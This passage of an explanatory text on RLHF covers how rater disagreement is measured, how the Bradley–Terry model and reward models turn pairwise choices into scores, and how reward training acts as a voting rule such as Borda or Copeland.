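People also change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

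People who had called one answer "much better" kept that preference 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models, which is reasonable, but the samples are so small that the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. It may also understate how consistent people are, because the scale included "about the same", and someone who switched to that from a slight preference presumably counted as inconsistent.

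Lubrano and colleagues found another case by accident. One of the three people predicting preferences had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched their own original choices on 60% of the pairs, slightly below their 64% on other people's conversations. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that having made a choice doesn't help much in reproducing it.

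Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the number of repeated scores may have been very small. Some of the change may also come from experts using the scale differently over time, which wouldn't necessarily change how they rank the proposals.

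### Is disagreement just noise?

A developer who treats disagreement as noise assumes that every pair has a right answer and that raters sometimes miss it. Stiennon and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose each rater is right with the same probability $p$ on every pair, and one rater's errors have nothing to do with another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

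$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

and $p$ is about 0.83. Now take the majority verdict of three raters. It is right when all three are right or when any two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

If a researcher, like a single rater, is right 83% of the time, and the majority of three raters is right 92% of the time, the researcher and the majority should agree about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

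The prediction is very close, but it would be just as close if nobody ever made a mistake. If, for every pair of summaries, 83% of people sincerely and permanently preferred one and 17% preferred the other, two people chosen at random would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would match a fourth person 78% of the time. The arithmetic is the same because it uses only the probability that a person picks the more popular summary, whether the others are making an error or have different taste.

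One pair of summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' paper shows how such a split can arise. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She fears she will cry and cause offence, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to burst into tears and offend her mother-in-law.

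Summary A covers more of the post but is inaccurate, since the poster never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical. But it's hard to say which group was wrong, and there would be a right answer only if somebody had decided how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

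The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is false, because agreement ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the pair and the rater. In the most extreme alternative, everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two raters would still agree 72% of the time, since random choices match on half of the remaining 56%. But the majority vote of three raters would also match a researcher only 72% of the time, because it would be random on the hard pairs too.

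The observed rise to 77% counts against that extreme. Many of the disputed pairs must have a more popular choice, which three votes are better than one at finding. This is useful to a developer, but it shows only which choice is more popular. Majority votes may not even produce a single ranking, because they can form a cycle. If one rater ranks three summaries A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

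### Looking for lasting differences

Single votes cannot separate noise from difference, but repeated votes can. If disagreement is noise, a person who judges the same pair twice will agree with themselves no more often than with somebody else. If it comes from settled differences in taste, they will agree with themselves much more often. Let $q_i$ be the chance that person $i$ picks the first output of a pair. Then, provided that people don't simply remember their earlier answers,

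$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$$

where the variance measures how much that chance differs from person to person. When people are all equally torn, the variance is zero and so is the gap. When 83% of them always prefer one output and 17% always prefer the other, self-agreement is 100%, agreement with others is 72%, and the gap is 28 points.

This formula requires both rates for the same pairs. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* isn't enough because each person judged answers to their own questions, and nobody else judged those pairs. That figure is lower than the 72% agreement between Stiennon and colleagues' raters, but this doesn't show that much disagreement is inconsistency. The tasks have little in common, and trained raters judging summaries may well be more consistent than untrained people judging answers about their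 own lives.

The other evidence is indirect. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. So most of what a reward model learned from some raters carried over to others, and differences between the groups seem to have been small. The result is weaker evidence about individuals, because the groups would also look alike if each contained a mix of people who prefer brief answers and people who prefer thorough ones. One company had also hired all of these raters and given them the same instructions.

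Lin and colleagues found more variety among their nine experts. They asked an AI model to score proposals using only a general description of the task. Its score exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2%. They then trained a separate version of the model for each expert, using a small number of that expert's scores. All nine versions came closer to their expert's scores on other proposals, though the gains ranged from less than half a percentage point to more than 36 points. The model would have had little to learn if the experts' scores had been mostly random.

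Lin and colleagues conclude that disagreement between experts can reflect real differences in professional judgement and that developers shouldn't always treat it as noise. That seems right, but their experiment supports a weaker claim, because a model can get closer to a strict expert's scores by learning to give low marks, even if the expert would rank the proposals in the same order as everyone else. A better test would train a model on one expert's comparisons and check whether it predicts that expert's later choices better than it predicts a colleague's.

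Lin and colleagues adjusted the model with information about each expert's background, then added the criteria that the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the model match seven of the nine experts less closely. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. An expert may also have a consistent standard without being able to state it, as with Hume's wine tasters.

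If people do differ in lasting ways, the differences might follow age, gender or background, but small studies can be misleading about this. When Lubrano and colleagues had data from only two of their three predictors, people seemed to be much better at predicting the preferences of someone of their own gender, with a correlation of 0.78. The apparent effect collapsed when they added data from the third predictor, a man who did about as well as the others on conversations that mostly involved women.

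## From choices to a model that scores quality

Raters contradict each other, and they see only a tiny fraction of the outputs a policy could produce. To train on their choices, a developer uses the Bradley–Terry model to reconcile the contradictions and then a neural network to score the outputs that no rater saw.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate tournament players. Elo ratings in chess follow the same formula on a different scale.

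### The Bradley–Terry model

The model is easiest to derive from odds. Suppose raters choose summary A over summary B in 75 of 100 comparisons, so the odds in A's favour are 3 to 1, and they choose B over C at the same odds. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain like this, so A should be chosen over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This makes it possible to give each output a score $s$, so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

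$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{1-P(A\text{ beats }B)} = s_A - s_B$$

Solving for the probability gives the usual form of the model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%.

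Adding 10 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people's choices can therefore reveal only the differences between scores. A score of 2 is neither good nor bad until the developer picks a reference point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, so a positive score means "better than a typical human summary".

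Thurstone's version is the simplified equation given earlier, solved for the probability. It uses a normal curve instead of the sigmoid:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below $z$. The two versions make almost the same predictions unless one output is far better than the other. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's version predicts 91%. If both win rates are 92% instead, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 130 comparisons, and Thurstone's version about once in 400. Bradley–Terry is probably safer here because raters sometimes click the wrong button, and it gives such upsets a higher probability. Its sigmoid is also easier to calculate than $\Phi$.

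### Three essays on one scale

Real choices rarely fit the chain exactly. Suppose raters compare each pair of three essays, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times, and A beats C 80 times. The first two results imply that A should beat C 90 times, so no set of scores can match all three results.

The standard solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores at which each essay's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Essay A won 155 of its 200 comparisons, B won 100 and C won 45. The results are symmetrical, so B can sit at zero with A at $s$ and C at $-s$, which leaves one equation to solve:

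$$100\,\sigma(s) + 100\,\sigma(2s) = 155$$

The solution is $s \approx 0.86$, so the scores are 0.86, 0 and −0.86.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 75% | 70% |
| B beats C | 75% | 70% |
| A beats C | 80% | 85% |

Each prediction is about five points off. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, chance would produce a misfit this large only about one time in twenty. The misfit may be luck, but it may also come from something specific to the pairing of A and C. For example, C might open with a joke that makes A look dull but makes no difference next to B. The model can't represent such an effect because it gives each essay a single score, whatever essay it is compared with.

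The scale also hides who made which choice. The 300 judgements could have come from 100 people who were all a little unsure, or from 100 people with fixed opinions:

- 70 people rank the essays A, B, C.
- 20 people rank them C, B, A.
- 5 people rank them A, C, B.
- 5 people rank them B, A, C.

These people would produce the same counts, and so the same scores. A fifth of them firmly believe that C is the best essay and A the worst, but the model treats their choices as random variation around a common order. When every pair gets the same number of judgements, the scores rank the essays by total wins, which is the same order as their Borda scores. An essay's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

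The loss is worst when the preferences form a cycle. If C had beaten A 75 times, each essay would have won 100 of its 200 comparisons. All three scores would be zero and every prediction would be 50%, even though raters had a clear favourite in each pair.

### From a list of scores to a reward model

The fitted scores cover only the essays that raters compared, so there is no score for a fourth essay. A reward model replaces this list of scores with a neural network that calculates a score from the text.

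Developers usually start from a language model, which already represents a great deal about the text it reads. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure. The model reads the prompt $x$ and the output $y$ and converts them into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the list has 4,096 entries. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network.) A language model would normally use these numbers to predict the next token. The developer removes that final layer and adds a scoring output, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

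$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of weights. If the developer adjusted only these weights, training would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the differences between the two outputs' numbers. But developers usually adjust the whole network.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are. This measure, called the loss, comes directly from the Bradley–Terry model:

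$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The output that the rater chose is $y_w$, and the other is $y_l$. Suppose the network gives the chosen summary a score of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.9. The difference is −0.5, so the network gave the rater's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If the chosen summary had scored two points higher than the other, the probability would have been 88% and the loss 0.13. Training pushes the scores apart about five times as hard in the first case, because the strength of the push is one minus the probability. Training therefore has the most effect on pairs where the network gave the rater's choice a low probability.

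Stiennon and colleagues trained on 64 comparisons at a time. In each step, the network scores both summaries in all 64 pairs, and the computer calculates the average loss. The computer then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The next step uses 64 new comparisons, so one pass through their roughly 65,000 comparisons takes about a thousand steps.

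They stopped after one pass through the data because most pairs have only one judgement, and a network that sees them repeatedly can memorise the winners and push the scores ever further apart. Stopping after one pass was long the accepted advice, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that more than one can help. Results also vary by chance, so Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten copies of each reward model, with different random starting weights and orders of data, and kept the most accurate.

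### Scoring what no rater has seen

A reward model can score a new output because it scores every output with the same parameters. When raters reject a summary that invents a fact, training lowers the score for text features that signal an invented fact, which also lowers the scores of other summaries with those features. This works only if the model has learned the right features.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models only on Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. In 66.5% of pairs, the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, gave the higher score to the summary that raters preferred. Raters agreed with each other on 66.9% of such pairs.

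They also asked raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. These results suggest that the model had learned to recognise more than fluent writing, though it did favour longer summaries.

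All of these outputs still resembled the ones the raters had judged. During training, a policy can move towards much stranger outputs, and good results on ordinary summaries are weak evidence that the scoring model will judge those accurately.

### More comparisons or a larger network

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how the amount of training data and the size of the reward model affect its accuracy. They trained models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

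Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 is three doublings, so the 56,000 extra judgements add about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, the next 3.3 points would take another 448,000. Enlarging the network takes more computing power but no more of the raters' time, so it was the better option at this scale.

Their 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single rater when trained on all the data. A reward model can be more accurate than a single rater because it combines many raters' choices, so their individual mistakes partly cancel. If each rater picks the more popular summary 83% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a reward model that always picked that summary would match a rater's choice 83% of the time, while a second rater would match it 72% of the time.

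Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took scaling much further by using votes instead of paid comparisons. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the winner. They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the benefit depended on what they tested:

- Some tests contained answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the question. More data helped models of every size to score these lower.
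- Others had a verifiable answer, as in mathematics and programming. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily with more data, but the smallest model didn't improve on any of them.
- In the last group, the "right" answer was whatever a person or an AI judge had preferred. More data brought no steady improvement at any size.

The researchers suspect that the voters' taste conflicts with that of the people and AI judges in the last group, for instance on how long or heavily formatted an answer should be. When they adjusted for style, the largest model did do better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help.

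They also used these models as a starting point for training on ordinary preference data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 comparisons, without the votes, predicted 63.3% of the choices made by users of Chatbot Arena. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on the 15 million votes and then on about 800,000 comparisons predicted 68.9%, a gain of less than six points despite its larger size and the additional data. On exam-style knowledge questions, the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score rose much more, from 63.6% to 79.3%. Much of the difference between the two gains is probably because each Arena choice comes from one untrained user, and another user might well have chosen differently.

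Careful data selection can matter more than model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human checks to guide AI judges, which then sorted through 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Its reward model with 1.7 billion parameters did better on average than the best earlier model with 70 billion.

Accuracy matters only because it leads to better outputs, and outputs may improve even more slowly than accuracy as comparisons are added. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and measured how much they improved a language model's answers. The gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, provided the language model could move far enough from its starting point to use what the reward model had learned.

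The reason is similar to why the best item in a random sample improves slowly as the sample grows. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. Under this law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by about 41%. The law fitted the results very closely, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model made all the choices. People disagree in ways that a single model does not, so the law might not hold for them.

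### What accuracy figures measure

A reward model's accuracy means little unless you know which test was used. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the best models had passed 95% on RewardBench, so the test could no longer separate them well. On RM-Bench, a harder test of similar skills, the best score was 70.1%.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. A reward model has to give the best of four answers the highest score, so random guessing gets 25%. Most of the prompts are real users' requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. Models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork team, averaged 84.1%.

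The average combines very different scores. That model scored 98.4% at spotting answers that drift off topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". A few lines of code can check for a letter, and Malik and colleagues used such programs to build this part of the test. For requirements like these, a developer is better off using a program than a reward model.

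RewardBench 2 measures correctness much more than taste. Malik and colleagues chose answers they could verify as right or wrong because they considered people's preferences too subjective for a test. That makes the scores more reliable, but a model that scores 84% may be no better than a lower-scoring one at predicting which of two good stories readers will like.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better training either. Malik and colleagues found that the trained policy can be much worse if the reward model was built from a different family of language models, even when the reward model scores well on the test. The two should therefore come from the same family.

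Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap in creative writing. They trained AI judges to pick the better of two stories, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train writing models, those that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched tests. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the best writer trained with an immediate judge reached an Elo rating of 961, compared with 803 for the best one trained with a reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, the first would win about 71% of comparisons with the second.

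One explanation is that a fixed test contains stories by people, whereas during training a judge has to compare two stories by the same model, and those stories change as the model learns. The evidence is limited, though, because a larger AI judge, not people, decided which writer was better. Like the judges that came out ahead, it answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. A smaller follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive. Larger judges did tend to train better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

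### Choosing which comparisons to pay for

If extra comparisons bring such small gains, it makes sense to choose them well. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison yields at most one bit of information, the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry. Many comparisons yield far less. If the scores already give A a 99% chance of being chosen over B, paying someone to compare them teaches the developer almost nothing.

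*Resorting Media Ratings* describes a simple example, a program that helps one person rank a list of films or books. After each answer, the program fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates how uncertain each score is. It then picks an item and has the person compare it with the item just above or just below, whichever has the more uncertain score. The program got stuck when it always started from the item with the most uncertain score, so it starts from a random item for two questions in three. By default, it stops after about $n \ln n$ questions for $n$ items. For 1,000 items, this is about 6,900 questions, compared with 499,500 for every possible pair.

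A reward model may give two summaries similar scores because it was trained on too few comparisons of summaries like them, and collecting more human judgements would then help. But the scores may also be similar because people are evenly split, which more judgements won't change. To tell these cases apart, a developer can train several reward models on the same data and see where their predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues used such differences in 2017 to choose which video clips to have people compare.

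A more exact method is to calculate the expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that reward model $m$ gives to A winning, $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, and $M$ is now the number of reward models. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when the probability is 50%, about 0.47 at 10% or 90%, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

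Suppose there are two reward models. If both give A a 50% chance of being chosen, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because both predict an even split among raters. If one gives A a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because either choice by the rater will be strong evidence against one of the models.

Training many large reward models takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik instead train one and track their uncertainty about a small number of combinations of its parameters, which lets them generate as many plausible reward models as they need. On simulated robot tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than the four alternatives they tested, and it ran much faster.

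The savings could be large for language models too. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a system that learned from fewer than 20,000 choices matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The system selected pairs by uncertainty, but it also updated the policy and the reward model as choices came in and slightly raised every reward signal, so the tenfold saving came from all these changes together.

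Active selection tends to send raters harder pairs, so they will agree less often even if they are as careful as before. A developer therefore still needs a random sample of pairs to measure agreement and accuracy fairly.

### What careless raters cost

So far, every choice has counted equally. Suppose that careful raters choose the better output 80% of the time, but 20% of raters click at random and are right half the time. The share of correct choices falls to

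$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.74$$

Now suppose instead that 10% of raters deliberately reverse their choices, perhaps because they resent the employer. They can tell which output is better as well as anyone, so they choose it only 20% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

One rater who reverses every choice does as much damage as two who don't look at the outputs.

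A drop from 80% to 74% makes the winning output harder to identify, though the same output still wins most often. A majority of three careful raters is right 89.6% of the time, while a majority of five raters from a pool with either kind of bad rater is right only 88.6% of the time. The gap between the two outputs' Bradley–Terry scores also shrinks by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05, so the quality difference looks smaller than careful raters think it is.

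The overall agreement rate falls from 68% to about 62% in both cases, so a developer needs each rater's individual agreement rate to tell which problem they have. In the first pool, a random clicker would agree with colleagues on 50% of shared questions. In the second, a careful rater would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 64% of the time, and a rater who reverses choices only 36%. With 100 shared questions per rater, most of these differences would be visible.

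These calculations assume that careful raters' mistakes are unrelated. If most of these raters make the same mistake, such as trusting confident wording, more votes will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Estimating reliability together with the scores

Many projects check raters with questions to which the developer already knows the answer. This costs money, and for matters of taste there may be no known answer. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each rater's reliability from the choices themselves, by adding a number $\beta$ for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

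$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ chooses A over B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_k (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

A careful rater has $\beta = 1$, which gives the ordinary formula. A rater with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with $\beta = -1$ reverses the careful rater's preferences.

Neither the scores nor the reliabilities are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating each. Given rough scores, it subtracts the loser's score from the winner's in each of a rater's choices and adds up the differences. A careful rater's total is clearly positive, a random clicker's is near zero and a reverser's is negative. The algorithm uses these totals to update each rater's reliability, $\beta$, then recalculates the scores with more weight on reliable raters, and repeats until the values barely change.

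An older method, Crowd-BT, treats unreliability differently. A rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $\beta$ and does the opposite the rest of the time, so $\beta$ = 0.5 means random choice:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ chooses A over B}) = \beta_k\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1-\beta_k)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

The two formulas describe different kinds of rater error. Under Crowd-BT, a rater with $\beta$ = 0.9 picks the worse output at least 10% of the time, however obvious the answer is. This fits someone who sometimes clicks without reading. In Shejole and colleagues' formula, a rater with a low positive $\beta$ struggles with close pairs but still gets obvious ones right, as would someone who reads everything but judges quality imprecisely.

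On real data the benefit was small. In one dataset, about 4,000 people made 250,000 judgements about which of two faces was older. The plain Bradley–Terry model put 79.0% of pairs in the right order of age, and Shejole and colleagues' method 79.2%. This dataset already excluded workers who failed easy questions, so there was little left to correct. On a much smaller set of judgements about which passage was harder to read, the plain model got 68.0%, the new method 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

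The methods proved useful when the researchers added fake raters to the face data. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some reversed the right answer. As the share of fake raters rose to 44%, the plain model's ranking got much worse, while the new method and two others with similar formulas held up best.

Reversing the sign of every score and every $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same, so the choices alone cannot show whether most raters are careful or most are reversing their answers. The method has to assume that the majority is right. This is reasonable for the ages of faces, which can be checked against birth dates, but riskier for essays. The 20 people who sincerely ranked the essays C, B, A disagree with the majority on every pair, so the algorithm would give them a negative $\beta$ and count their votes for C as evidence for A.

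## Whose judgement the single score represents

Fitting one score to people who disagree amounts to holding a vote. The 20 people who ranked the three essays C, B, A were outvoted on every pair. Other people might have lost under a different voting rule, so both the rule used in training and the choice of voters matter.

### Training as an election

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that if a developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each output any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the outputs for a prompt by their Borda scores, or average win rates. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this ranking rule in the 18th century.

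The proof is short. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer output $y$ to output $z$, and let $D(z)$ be how often $z$ turns up in the comparisons. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score no longer reduces the loss. For the score $r(y)$, this condition works out as

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

The right side is $y$'s Borda score. The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$, so the equation matches predicted wins to actual wins, as in the example of the three essays. Every term on the left increases with $r(y)$, so ranking outputs by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

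The proof does not assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The theorem holds even if people have fixed and opposite opinions, but in that case fitting the model amounts to counting their votes rather than measuring a shared standard.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. In each person's ranking, a colour gets one point for every colour below it.

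| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Red gets the most points, although three of the five people rank blue first. With blue at zero, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green. These scores predict that a person will choose red over blue 58% of the time, but only 40% of these people would.

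Maura-Rivero and colleagues think blue should win because a majority wants it. A defender of red could point out that nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. It would help to know how much those two dislike blue, but as Whitfill and Slocum showed, we can't learn that from choices alone.

The influence of green, which is nobody's first choice, is harder to defend. If green had never been an option, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this by training a small language model to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing two colours and one of the simulated people. After ordinary RLHF, the model named red almost every time, but it almost always named blue when they left green out of the comparisons.

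The winner also changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, a step that looks like data cleaning. Blue then beats both other colours and gets the highest score. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is called Copeland's rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects have applied it by reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority label. This reduction also discards the size of each majority, so a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win.

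In real preference data, most pairs have only one judgement, whereas each pair in the colour experiment came up hundreds of times with different people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by other researchers that RLHF does follow majorities when a single rater judges each pair. A reward model trained on real data pools many similar pairs, so it probably falls somewhere between that case and the colour experiment.

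### Compromise answers and near-duplicates

Borda's rule favours outputs that most people find acceptable over outputs that some love and others hate. Suppose 100 people rank five opening lines for a story. Of these, 55 put a strange, funny line first and the other 45 put it last, while everyone puts a plain line second. The plain line beats three of the four alternatives in every ranking, so its Borda score is 75%. The funny line's score is 55%, even though a majority prefers it to each of the others.

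The compromise may be the better choice for an assistant that answers strangers' questions about tax, but it is likely to make fiction bland. The essay *Can Machines Learn Taste?* attributes dull AI writing partly to RLHF, because raters like agreeable and safe answers. That preference would make the outputs dull even if all raters agreed, and Borda's rule can make them duller when raters disagree.

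The score also depends on how many versions of each answer the raters see. Suppose a language model writes nine answers to the colour question, four naming red, four blue and one green. If people care only about the colour, a blue answer beats a randomly drawn answer 56% of the time and a red one 51%, counting ties as half a win. If the model then writes two more versions of the green answer, blue stays at 56% but red rises to 60% and overtakes it, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

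This is a practical problem because language models tend to produce many rewordings of a few answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues that weights each output by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Rewordings then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. The developer has to decide what counts as close. Treating a polite answer and a blunt one as near-duplicates, for example, assumes that politeness hardly matters.

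### How a unanimous preference can lose

If everyone prefers one output to another, Borda's rule always ranks the preferred output higher. A reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the text instead of setting each output's score separately. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) analyses a case of this kind that Ge and colleagues discovered.

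A version of it works as follows. A simple reward model scores answers on two features, detail and clarity:

- Answer A has 3 units of detail and 2 of clarity.
- Answer B has 2 units of detail and 2 of clarity.
- Answer C has 1 unit of each.

Answer A has one more unit of detail than B, and B has one more unit of both detail and clarity than C. Sixty percent of raters value detail and clarity equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% care only about having less detail, so they rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 60–40, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Adding a unit of detail therefore raises the score as much as adding a unit of both detail and clarity, which means the scores give clarity no weight.

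A revision of C could lose a little detail and gain slightly more in clarity. Everyone would prefer it, the majority for its clarity and the minority for its brevity, but the reward model would score it below C because it rewards only detail. Asking raters to compare the two versions doesn't necessarily help. In the case Ge and colleagues found, the training data contains near-copies of all three answers, but such small differences have almost no effect on the loss.

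Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur in more complicated formulas and in small neural networks. The networks in real reward models are far larger, and developers usually adjust the features as well, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. They also find that simple reward models respect unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the comparisons evenly cover every kind of difference between answers. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more varied pairs for raters to compare.

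### What raters are there to do

Whether a developer should count every vote depends on why it is asking raters to judge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the second, they supply evidence, either about a fact or about what some community thinks. In the third, they hold authority, which means that their choices bind the developer because of who they are, as a jury's verdict binds a court. Each role calls for different raters, different questions and a different response to a 3–2 split.

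| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | What to do with a 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat it as error, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the 60–40 split, since it is the finding |
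| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | Start from majority rule, but ask whether it is fair to the minority |

The right way to check raters depends on their role. If they are meant to extend the designers' judgement, it makes sense to compare their choices with the designers' own. High agreement between raters is a good sign if they are applying the designers' standard or reporting a fact. But neither test suits raters who represent a divided public, because a good sample of that public should disagree.

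Coyne classes OpenAI's summary project and InstructGPT as extension, since the researchers wrote that they were training towards their own judgements. Anthropic's early work on helpfulness and harmlessness comes closer to evidence, since its researchers let raters interpret those words for themselves and didn't select raters for agreement. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, in which the developer specifies which groups of raters decide, and in what proportions. That example seems doubtful, since the developer keeps much of the power by choosing the jury.

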